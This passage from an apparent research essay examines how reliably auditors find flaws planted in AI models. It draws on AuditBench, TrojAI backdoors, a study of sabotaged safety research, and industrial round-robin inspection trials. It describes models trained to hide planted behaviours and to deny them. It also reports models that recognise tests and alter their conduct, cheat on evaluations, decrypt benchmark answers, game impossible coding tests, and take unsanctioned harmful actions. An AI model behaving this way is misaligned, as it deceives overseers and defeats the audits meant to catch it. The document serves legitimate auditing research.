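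The second agent red-teams a model by holding hundreds of conversations with it in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives a 95% lower bound of 39% on its detection rate for similar ones. A person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced, so this result is for the agent and its reviewer together.

The third agent is told which behaviour to look for and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The 88% and the 13% were measured on different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that checking for a named flaw is much easier than working out what the flaw is.

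### Thirteen sets of tools and 56 models

*AuditBench* tests one agent on many more flaws. Its 56 models combine 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one (demonstrations or synthetic documents) and two ways of training the model not to confess. The weaker method trains the model to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalises answers that do. Models need some such training to be a fair test, because without it those trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations to about 9%.

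The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one of the following tools.

| Tool | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Replies that begin with words the agent has chosen |
| User sampling | Messages that the model writes in the user's place |
| Text completion | The model's continuation of plain text, without chat formatting |
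| Petri | Summaries and transcripts of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations out of about 318 |
| Scaffolded prefilling, user sampling and text completion (three tools) | Up to 100 outputs at a time, from inputs written by a second AI model |
| Honesty steering and prefill steering (two tools) | Each reply, next to one made after shifting the model's activations towards honesty or confession |
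| Sparse autoencoders | Labelled features that are active on 50 general questions |
| Logit lens | Likely next words, decoded from an intermediate layer on the same questions |
| Activation oracles | Descriptions in words of the activations on the same questions |

The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to ten predictions. A run succeeds if an AI judge decides that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on every model, for 896 runs in all.

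The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best scaffolded tool. A run counted as a success if the flaw appeared anywhere on the agent's list of ten predictions, so a developer might still have to rule out nine wrong predictions to find the right one.

The rates are also less certain than they would be with 896 independent runs, because the runs cover only 14 kinds of flaw. If results for the same kind of flaw have a correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs are equivalent to about 28 independent ones by the earlier formula for effective sample size. The standard error of the 35.5% rate is then about 9 percentage points instead of 1.6. The ranking of the tools is more reliable than the rates, because every tool was tested on the same models.

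Detection rates depended more on how the models were trained than on which tool the agent had. The agent averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker anti-confession training. It averaged 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger anti-confession training, KTO. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The best scaffolded tool's overall lead of 22.5 points therefore comes almost entirely from the other three groups, where its lead must have averaged at least 29 points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a flaw that arose naturally, so *AuditBench* recommends testing tools on all four.

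These are corrected results. After the first release, the researchers scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of them, the audited model had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but five of these transcripts came from KTO models. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs for those models had contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with an invented message fell from 66.3% to 0.6% on a set of test prompts. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% before the correction and hardly changed.

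### Where interpretability tools helped and where they hurt

Sparse autoencoders helped most clearly with a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The model had learned this from documents and had the weaker anti-confession training. The agent identified the flaw in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The active features included AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model showed the bias.

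For a single model chosen in advance, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But across the 672 comparisons between 12 tools and 56 models, chance could produce up to about five differences this large. The content of the features makes luck unlikely to explain this one. A bigger concern is that the researchers had set the autoencoder's filters using 12 of the benchmark's models, including this one, so the result may overstate the tool's performance. Other tools also did better on the same model. The flaw was found in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

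Activation oracles were the best white-box tool in the benchmark's first release. The faulty KTO data had not affected the document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, and in this group activation oracles beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Honesty steering lowered the agent's success in the same group by 11 points. Steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted effort following them up.

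No white-box tool helped with Contextual Optimism, the flaw in which a model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the audited model writes messages in the user's place, found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. This tool exposes a trigger by getting the model to reproduce the kind of conversation it was trained on. A naturally arising flaw might not have training conversations in which its trigger appears so plainly.

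*AuditBench* ranks particular versions of these tools on particular kinds of model, so it does not show that white-box methods are inherently weaker than prompting. The agent can give the scaffolded tools a hint and ask for another hundred outputs, but it can't point the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools, which return fixed results from 50 general questions, at a topic it has become suspicious of. None of the white-box tools compares the audited model with the original, although such comparisons had revealed what other test models were narrowly trained on. How a model is trained also affects how readable its flaws are, and Szablewski and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models seem to give an optimistic picture of interpretability methods.

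### Evidence that the agent fails to use

A tool can reveal a flaw without helping the agent to find it. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap, and measures it by also testing the tools without the agent. One test gave a tool's output directly to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked for ten predictions. In another, a stronger model that knew the real flaw judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The second test is easier to pass, because a clue is much easier to recognise when the judge already knows the answer. Some tools that did well in these tests helped the agent very little.

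One reason is that the agent often leaves a tool unused. It never called text completion in two-thirds of the runs where the tool was available. In document-trained models, scaffolded text completion reliably exposes certain behaviours, but the agent with the ordinary version found them in only about 15% of runs. If it called the tool in a third of those runs too, it found the behaviour in fewer than half of the runs where it used the tool. The scaffolded version avoids much of this problem by writing many varied inputs for the agent.

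Prefilling had a similar weakness. The agent often started the model's response with words the model would probably have used anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

Tools can also divert the agent from better methods. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used them to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. On document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points. Petri exposed some flaws that chat alone tended to miss, particularly those that develop over several turns, but the agent missed others that it would normally have found.

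The agent may draw the wrong conclusion even when it has good evidence. One model writes code that passes the listed test cases of an impossible problem and presents it as a full solution. The autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this change directly, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy.

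Results from Prasanna and colleagues suggest that simple questions can reveal more than the agent usually finds. Their blind auditor identified at least the topic of the flaw in 80% of attempts when given 20 answers, instead of three, from each of the 14 document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession training. *AuditBench*'s agent averaged 51.3% on the same group, though it could have asked the same questions. But the comparison favors the blind auditor, which was a stronger model, got credit for the topic alone and benefited from the ban on denying a goal, which also causes many false alarms.

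The 58.0% success rate is specific to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a particular tool, prompt and 25,000-token limit. A more capable agent might use the same tools much better, so tools that looked useless in this trial could still be valuable.

### What a detection curve would add

An average success rate depends on which flaws the benchmark contains. Suppose chat alone finds 90% of common flaws and 10% of rare ones, while a new tool finds 70% and 60%. On a benchmark with seven common and seven rare flaws, chat scores 50% and the tool 65%. With 11 common and three rare flaws, chat scores 73% and the tool 68%, so the ranking reverses although neither method has changed. Plotting a detection curve for each method would show where the curves cross, and a developer could then choose between the methods based on the size of flaw that matters.

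*AuditBench* tests how strongly each model shows its flaw, and every model with a flaw scored higher than the original model. These scores describe behavior once the trigger is present, but the agent's success with chat alone seems to depend more on how often the flaw appears without any special effort. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of flaw size to plot the agent's success against.

Two other papers help separate these measures. Prasanna and colleagues counted how often document-trained models showed their flaws in response to ordinary requests. Kane and colleagues checked whether versions of the models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B clearly showed their flaws in response to trigger prompts.

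| Flaw | In ordinary replies | Passed the trigger check? | Found with chat alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | More than 80% | No | Reliably |
| Self-promotion | Common | No | Reliably |
| Seeking emotional attachment | Common | Yes | Reliably |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Arises when specific laws come up | Yes | In 1 of 16 runs on one model |
| Contextual Optimism | About 0.01% | Yes | Rarely |

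For these five flaws, detection with chat alone follows how often the flaw appears in ordinary use, not how often it appears when triggered, as the counting formula would predict. An agent that read 100 ordinary replies and recognised the flaw whenever it appeared would be almost certain to notice the flattery but would have only a 1% chance of seeing Contextual Optimism. Scaffolded user sampling found Contextual Optimism in 29 of 32 runs. If detection were plotted against overall rate, the curve for scaffolded user sampling might therefore be much flatter than the curve for chat.

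There is too little evidence to draw either curve. The table combines different versions of the models, and a flaw could fail the trigger check because the original Qwen model already behaved that way. Flattery and Contextual Optimism also differ in far more than frequency. Flattery is visible in a single reply, while Contextual Optimism becomes clear only when someone compares how the model treats different users.

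Depending on the training recipe, models that show their flaws more often can be harder to audit. Prasanna and colleagues found that document-trained models with KTO showed their flaws in ordinary replies more often than those with the weaker anti-confession training, sometimes in strange and incoherent ways. Yet the KTO models are harder to audit. The faulty training data may explain some of this, since the models they observed could have been the uncorrected ones.

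*AuditBench* did not deliberately vary the strength of any flaw, so its results can't show how detection changes as a flaw grows. An experimenter could measure this with Contextual Optimism by widening its trigger in steps, from Anthropic researchers to all AI researchers, all scientists, and then everyone. The flaw would stay the same while its overall rate rose by several orders of magnitude. Running the agent on each version, with and without scaffolded user sampling, would give two curves of detection rate against the flaw's overall rate.

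*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures interpretability tools by how much they improve an agent's performance, but notes that it is unclear whether improvements on planted behaviours transfer to naturally occurring ones.

### Retraining a small part of the model

All the tools in *AuditBench* depend on the agent to work out what the flaw is. Limited-parameter finetuning instead tests for a flaw the auditor already suspects, and the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues used this method to calculate the ratio discussed earlier as a measure of flaw size.

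The auditor trains the model on a few hundred open examples of the behaviour for about 100 steps, updating only a random fraction of its trainable parameters, and does the same with a comparison model or a comparison behaviour. The size of the fraction matters because neither model learns anything if it is too small, while both learn the behaviour easily if it is too large, and the difference between them disappears.

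| Model and flaw | Comparison | Fraction that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Five test models that misbehave when nobody reviews their answers | Matched clean controls | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven *AuditBench* models | Their original model, Qwen3-14B | Clearest at 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it, which expresses distress in long conversations | Two other companies' models | 15–25% |
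| The same Gemma model | Learning to answer in Greek or to mention birds constantly | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which falsely claims to have run code | Learning angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The auditor's examples needn't match the flaw exactly. For the *AuditBench* model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for releasing advanced AI quickly. The model still learned this behaviour more readily than the original Qwen model did.

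The method separated all seven *AuditBench* models from the comparison model, which is encouraging, but these were the seven of 13 that had passed the check for showing their flaws clearly. The comparison model was also the original without the extra training, so that training, rather than the flaw, could explain part of the difference. The five test models with matched controls are better evidence on this point, though they all share one kind of trigger. The method also worked on two flaws that nobody planted, Qwen3.6's false claims and Gemma's distress.

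Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses flaws or raises false alarms, and they did not test it against other methods in a realistic audit. The method's seven successes can't be compared with the agent's 35.5% or 58.0%, because the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. A fairer trial would give the method to the agent as another tool, let the agent choose which behaviours to test, and count how often it reported the right one.

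Testing many suspicions would take a manageable amount of computing on a model of this size. The *AuditBench* experiments used about 72 hours on a single high-end processor for what appear to be 490 training runs, or roughly nine minutes each. Checking 100 suspected behaviours, with five runs each on the model and a control, would take about 150 hours. False alarms could limit such an audit more than computing does. If each check had a 5% false alarm rate, 100 checks on a clean model would produce about five false alarms, so the auditor would need a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

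## Repeating the trial across auditors and laboratories

A detection curve from a single auditor reflects both the method and that auditor's skill. Suppose half of all qualified auditors find 95% of flaws of a given size and the other half find 45%. The method's average probability of detection is 70%, but a trial with one auditor will give a figure near 95% or near 45%. Adding more test models makes the estimate of that auditor's rate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 70%. *AuditBench* has this limitation because one agent produced all its detection rates. To separate the method's effect from the auditor's, several teams have to inspect the same specimens. Engineers have run such round-robin trials for about half a century.

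### Cracked aircraft parts and reactor steel

In the 1970s, the US Air Force sent cracked pieces of aircraft structure from base to base for its technicians to inspect. The study, known as "Have Cracks Will Travel", showed that inspections at Air Force facilities were not reliable enough.

*Evaluation of NDE Reliability Characterization* (Berens and Hovey, 1981) used the trial's data to work out how to analyse such trials. It allowed cracks of the same length to have different detection probabilities, and defined the curve as the average probability at each length. The definition also requires "representative inspectors", which rules out testing only a company's best one. The Air Force now expects a new inspection procedure to work when typical field and depot inspectors use it.

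Nuclear engineers organised larger trials. In the first PISC trial, teams used ultrasound to look for planted flaws in thick steel plates, and the standard procedure performed rather poorly. In the second, 50 teams in 15 countries inspected four steel assemblies with 120 flaws. The inspections took two and a half years, and the organisers then cut up the assemblies to check what flaws they contained.

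Crutzen, in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*, attributes some of the differences between procedures to their alarm thresholds. An ultrasonic inspector records an echo only if it exceeds a set fraction of a reference level. Lowering that fraction from 50% to 20% raised the detection rate, and inspectors correctly rejected more of the serious flaws. But a structure accepted at 50% will show many new indications when inspected at 20%.

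Skill and time also mattered. Procedures that combined standard and advanced techniques gave nearly perfect results, but most needed highly qualified staff and several weeks of data handling. Advanced techniques for measuring flaws sometimes failed, according to Crutzen partly because they depended too much on their developers or on very skilled operators, and partly because some teams, accustomed mainly to artificial flaws, didn't believe their own instruments. The auditors in the sandbagging game made a similar mistake when they distrusted the probes that had correctly identified Cedar.

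The trial also exposed a problem with the blocks that inspectors used to set up their equipment. The blocks contained rounder flaws, which were much easier to find than smooth, sharp-edged cracks, the hardest flaws to detect. Good results on a block were therefore weak evidence that a team could find a fatigue crack. A round robin on AI models would have the same weakness if all its test models leaked their training data.

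Crutzen called for lower recording thresholds, more probes and proper validation of each procedure on realistic flaws. Formal qualification later became normal, and all but one of the procedures in the blind trial described next had passed it.

### Nine procedures on the same welds

PARENT was a programme led by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with partners in five other countries. In its blind trial, 14 commercial teams carried out 71 inspections using 23 procedures. *Results of Blind Testing for the Program to Assess the Reliability* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017) gives detection curves for nine procedures the teams used on small pipe welds. Eight of these procedures covered the same 28 cracks, and the ninth, used by team 25, covered 12 of them.

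| Ultrasonic technique | Team | Curve at zero depth | Detection of a 10 mm deep crack | Approximate a90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased array | 115 | 6% | 97% | 8 mm |
| Time-of-flight diffraction | 117 | 4% | 92% | 10 mm |
| Phased array | 128 | 11% | 89% | 10 mm |
| Phased array | 108 | 5% | 84% | 11 mm |
| Conventional | 108 | 6% | 81% | 12 mm |
| Conventional | 134 | 9% | 59% | 17 mm |
| Phased array | 126 | 3% | 33% | 21 mm |
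| Conventional, not qualified | 25 | 11% | 26% | Over 30 mm |
| Conventional | 126 | 8% | 23% | Over 30 mm |

The numbers identifying the 14 teams come from the procedures' codes. The a90 values are interpolations between published points on each curve.

Differences in reporting thresholds cannot explain this spread. The value at zero depth is a rough guide to how often a procedure reports a crack in sound metal. The two weakest procedures had values of 11% and 8%, higher than most of the others. If the successful teams had found more cracks only because they reported more, theirs would have been the higher values.

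Teams 108 and 126 each used two techniques, so we can compare the effect of the team with that of the technique. In log-odds, team 108 scored 1.66 with phased array and 1.45 with conventional ultrasound, while team 126 scored −0.71 and −1.21. The average gap between the teams is about 2.5, compared with about 0.4 between the techniques. Someone who compared only team 108's conventional ultrasound with team 126's phased array would have concluded that conventional ultrasound was far better, although phased array did better within each team.

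Team 108's advantage also depended on the specimen. On large pipe welds inspected from the outside, its detection rate for 10 mm cracks fell to 16% with both techniques, while team 126's was 24% with phased array and 15% with conventional ultrasound. Teams may therefore rank differently on different kinds of specimen.

Each curve is based on only a few cracks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Meyer and Heasler still conclude that procedures using similar techniques can differ significantly, and they call for further work to separate the effects of equipment, human factors and other causes. The trial couldn't separate these effects because each team used its own procedure.

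In PARENT, phased array and time-of-flight diffraction performed substantially better than in the programme's predecessor. Less mature techniques went through a separate open trial, in which teams knew where the flaws were. Meyer and Holmes (2018) later reported a blind test of these techniques in *Blind Testing of PARENT Open Techniques Results*. The NRC sponsored a common analysis of an earlier series of trials, run between 1981 and 1990, so that engineers could measure the effect of new technology.

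### 104 audits of research records

The nearest AI counterpart is a study in which people audited research records instead of models. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions designed to reach misleading conclusions. Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits of the 22 records, three to six per record. They had 90 minutes of working time per record and could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

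The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The area equals the chance that an audit of a randomly chosen sabotaged record gives a higher probability of sabotage than an audit of a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Auditor | Area under the ROC curve | Sabotage mechanisms fully identified |
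|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

The 95% interval for people runs from 0.37 to 0.77, so the study doesn't show that they did better than guessing. By average squared error, their probabilities were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time. The two models probably identify more mechanisms than people, since they did so in at least 94% of the resampled datasets. The evidence that the models are better at telling sabotaged records from honest ones is weaker.

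People and models worked under different conditions. People received two AI-written audits of each record and learned the right answer after each attempt. The models had neither advantage and couldn't run experiments, but the researchers developed the models' instructions on four of the ten experiments. Without those four, Fable 5.1 scored 0.79 and people 0.51, so tuning on those experiments does not explain the models' lead.

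No threshold gave the human auditors both good detection and few false alarms.

| Flag the record if the probability of sabotage is at least | Sabotaged records flagged | Honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% |

Honest research also contains errors and questionable choices, which can look as suspicious as the benign models' quirks did in the sandbagging game.

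### How much auditors differed, and what pooling gained

Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, the average squared error of their probabilities ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The scores of the middle half of these auditors spanned 0.12, which fell to 0.09 after Shenoy and colleagues adjusted for how hard each record was. Some of the spread therefore came from the records people received, and with so few audits per person, much of the rest could be luck. Neither self-reported experience nor the number of audits already completed clearly predicted performance.

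Different people identified different mechanisms, so combining their reports helped. With half credit for partial identification, a single audit averaged 21.9%. Taking the better result from two people for each mechanism raised the score to 33.9%, and taking the best from everyone who had audited the record raised it to 47.0%. Two reports from Fable 5.1, written under different instructions, scored 45.5% together, compared with 37.1% for one.

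If two people's results were independent, and these scores behaved like probabilities, the pair would have reached 39%:

1 − (1 − 0.219)² = 39%

The observed 33.9% is lower because people tended to miss the same mechanisms. This figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between two people's results on the same mechanism. Even all the human and AI reports combined did not fully identify 13 of the 33 mechanisms, so some misses occurred because of the flaws themselves rather than the choice of auditor.

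Several short audits together also seemed to do better than one long one. For the most important mechanisms, three people's 30-minute reports scored 39.0% together, against 25.2% for a single 90-minute report. This comparison was made after the fact, since everyone expected to have the full 90 minutes. All the pooled scores also assume that someone can recognise the correct diagnosis among the wrong ones. Auditors' confidence was little help with this, with a median of 30% for suggestions that matched a real mechanism and 20% for those that didn't.

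The study can't provide a detection curve. Shenoy and colleagues measured how far each sabotaged report departed from the honest conclusion, which is a natural candidate for flaw size, but it barely correlated (0.10) with how suspicious people were. The saboteur's own rating of how easy each case would be to catch was a better predictor, correlating at 0.53 with how much people identified. No person or model identified anything in the cases the saboteur rated hardest. The saboteur, a single researcher, produced all 12 sabotaged records, so the study varies the auditor far more than the source of the flaws.

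### Shared specimens for AI models

The largest shared exercise on AI models themselves is TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It dealt with backdoors, which its researchers call Trojans. In each round, the organisers trained a large set of neural networks and planted backdoors in some of them. The first round used image classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and later rounds covered language models and other systems. Teams submitted software that estimated the probability that a model had a backdoor, and the US standards institute NIST ran it on models the teams had never seen.

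TrojAI blind-tested detectors from several teams on models with known flaws and on clean controls. Because the teams handed over finished software, nobody could adjust a threshold after looking at the test models. But the detectors had a much narrower task than an auditor does, because they only had to determine whether a model had a backdoor of a broadly known kind. Each team also submitted its own detector, so the effect of the team could not be separated from the effect of the method, a problem PARENT shared.

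The programme's final report discusses "natural" Trojans, inputs that act like a backdoor trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. If a detector flags a clean control because of a natural Trojan, the trial records a false alarm even though the detector has found a real weakness. A round robin on language models needs a rule for such cases before it starts, such as having a referee try to reproduce every reported flaw.

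National AI safety institutes have also run joint tests to make their testing methods comparable. The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first in late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and later exercises included more countries, other languages and AI agents. Nobody had planted flaws in the models, so the results can show whether the institutes agree but not how many flaws they miss.

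| Exercise | Inspected | Known flaws? | Blind? | Several teams? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hidden-objective game | One language model | Yes, one | Yes | Four |
| Research-sabotage study | Research records | Yes | Yes | 25 individuals |
| TrojAI | Neural networks | Yes, backdoors | Yes | Yes, through their software |
| Safety institutes' joint tests | Language models | No | No | Yes |

None of these exercises had several teams conduct open-ended audits of many language models with different known flaws.

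### A round robin for test models

Such a trial could use 120 test models, half with planted flaws of graded size and half clean. Four laboratories would each build 30 models, so that the results don't depend on one group's way of planting flaws. Six of twelve teams would audit each model, three with each of two tools, and no team would audit models from its own laboratory. This makes 720 audits, or 60 per team.

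Each team would use both tools, but never both on the same model. With this crossed design, researchers could tell a good technique from a good team, which they couldn't do in PARENT. AI agents don't remember earlier audits, so they could audit every model with both tools, several times.

The work would take each team 24 hours at the 24 minutes per model that Bowman needed in Anthropic's saboteur trial, or 90 hours at the 90 minutes that Shenoy and colleagues allowed. Each team would examine about 30 clean controls, enough to show that its false alarm rate is below 10% if it flags none of them. Following the Department of Defense's recommendation of three clean sites for every flawed one would double the work.

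A neutral host would keep the models on its own servers, where teams could run white-box tools without downloading the weights. Steel specimens had to travel from team to team, but all the teams can audit copies of a model in the same week, which leaves less time for answers to leak. The host should withhold all feedback until every team has finished, because auditors who got feedback after each audit would learn the habits of the people who planted the flaws. PARENT also had invigilators in each region who reviewed procedures and monitored the teams, and national safety institutes could do that job for AI audits.

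The analysis would extend the earlier formula for the detection curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(size) + tool + team + model + pairing of team and flaw type

The team and model terms are random effects, and their variances measure how much auditors differ and how much flaws of the same size differ. Two tools are too few to estimate a variance, so the analyst should estimate the difference between them directly. The last term allows for teams that are good at one kind of flaw and poor at another, as team 108 was with small and large pipes.

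The X-ray trial by Xia and colleagues had the same kind of crossed design. Differences between inspectors accounted for about 7% of the variance in the depth at which a crack became detectable, and the pairing of inspector and crack accounted for less than 1%. The PARENT teams differed much more, possibly because they brought their own equipment and procedures, while the inspectors in the X-ray trial all used the same images, screen and display settings.

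The number of teams limits how precisely the trial can estimate the spread between them. Even if the trial measured each team's performance perfectly, five teams would give a 95% interval for the standard deviation running from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 12 teams, the interval would narrow to 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

a90 could differ considerably between teams. In the invented trial of 60 models, a90 was 3% of conversations and the slope b₁ was 3.2. Teams 108 and 126 differed by 2.5 in log-odds on small pipes. If a second team auditing the models were worse than the first by the same amount, its a90 would be about six times larger, or 18%. A developer choosing an outside auditor would therefore need that team's own a90, or an a90 for a team drawn at random, instead of the best team's result.

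The best way to improve the audit depends on which source of variance is largest. If results vary most between teams, better training, a stricter common procedure or a second team should help. If they vary most between models with flaws of the same size, all the teams will tend to miss the same flaws, and the developer needs a different tool. The host should also hold back some models for later rounds, because testing a new auditing agent on models that nobody has seen would show whether detection has improved since the last round.

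## Models that behave differently when tested

The main objection to detection curves for AI models is that a model, unlike a crack, may notice the inspection. The objection has three steps:

- A detection curve assumes that the flaw does not respond to the inspection.
- A capable model may recognise an audit and behave well during it.
- A curve measured on test models may therefore not hold for the model that a developer wants to release.

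### When a response to the audit matters

The assumption is stricter than necessary. A fatigue crack can close up when the load comes off a part, which makes it harder to find. If cracks close in the trial as they do in service, the curve already accounts for the added difficulty.

A trial will underestimate an audit's a90 if the audited model conceals its flaw more than the test models did. Suppose an audit finds 90% of flaws that appear in 0.1% of its conversations. If every flawed model misbehaves a tenth as often in audits as in real use, the audit's a90 is 1% of real conversations, and a trial that measures flaw size in real use will give the right figure. But if the released model does this while the test models behave the same in both settings, the trial will give an a90 of 0.1%, which is ten times too small for the released model.

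### How well models recognise tests

Recent models can often tell a test from real use when someone asks them to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about where each transcript came from. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6; guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

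Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so unprompted. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test. Writing style also affects the scores. All the judges tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models.

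Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but they can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Removing these mentions from training data may not prevent test awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes filtering such examples out of an early stage of training and then seeing test awareness rise again later.

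Anthropic also checks whether a model recognises a test without saying so. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 did both in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card, its published report on a model's testing, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore doesn't mean that the model hid misbehaviour in 43% of audits.

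### Recognition can make behaviour better or worse

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), comes closer to measuring the effect. It used a task designed to tempt the model to cheat, with and without an opening sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

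The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The sentence may also have worked as a hint about how to behave. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test in some runs without the sentence, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

Other models have misbehaved despite recognising a test, and sometimes because they recognised it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" in its reasoning but still took covert actions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

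In the institute's hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

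A model that recognises an audit can therefore show a flaw more or less often during it. If recognition raises the flaw's rate in the audited model but not in the test models, the measured a90 understates how well the audit detects flaws. The effect also varies between models, so a correction measured on one may be wrong for another. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, steering several open models towards or away from test awareness changed their safety behaviour in different ways.

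Better behaviour in a newer model is also hard to interpret. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could lead to an audit that finds no flaws, but only improved training would make the model safer after release.

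### Making audits look like real use

To behave well only in audits, a model must be able to distinguish them from real use. Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, argues that it is acceptable for a model to always suspect it is being tested, as long as it is just as suspicious in real use. He reports making one set of tests indistinguishable from real data.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make audits by the automated tool Petri more realistic. Petri normally invents the audited model's instructions, tools and code, so they gave it a library of real ones to copy or adapt. They ran 50 audits to see whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat when a user asked it to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Altering that test, for example, would count as cheating.

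A judge, also Sonnet 4.5, then compared each audit transcript with 25 real transcripts and decided which of each pair was real. The real transcripts came from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit as real, and it would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Access to the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

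The win rate doesn't directly measure whether the audited model noticed the test. The judge read a finished transcript next to a real one, while the audited model saw only its own conversation as it unfolded. The win rate also depends on which real transcripts are used. When the judge compared real conversations with each other, it tended to pick the harmful ones as tests, so an alarming subject can make a real conversation look like a test.

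This limits how much realistic materials can help. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was near zero even with the materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Giving Petri examples of real users' messages also did little for audits of sycophancy.

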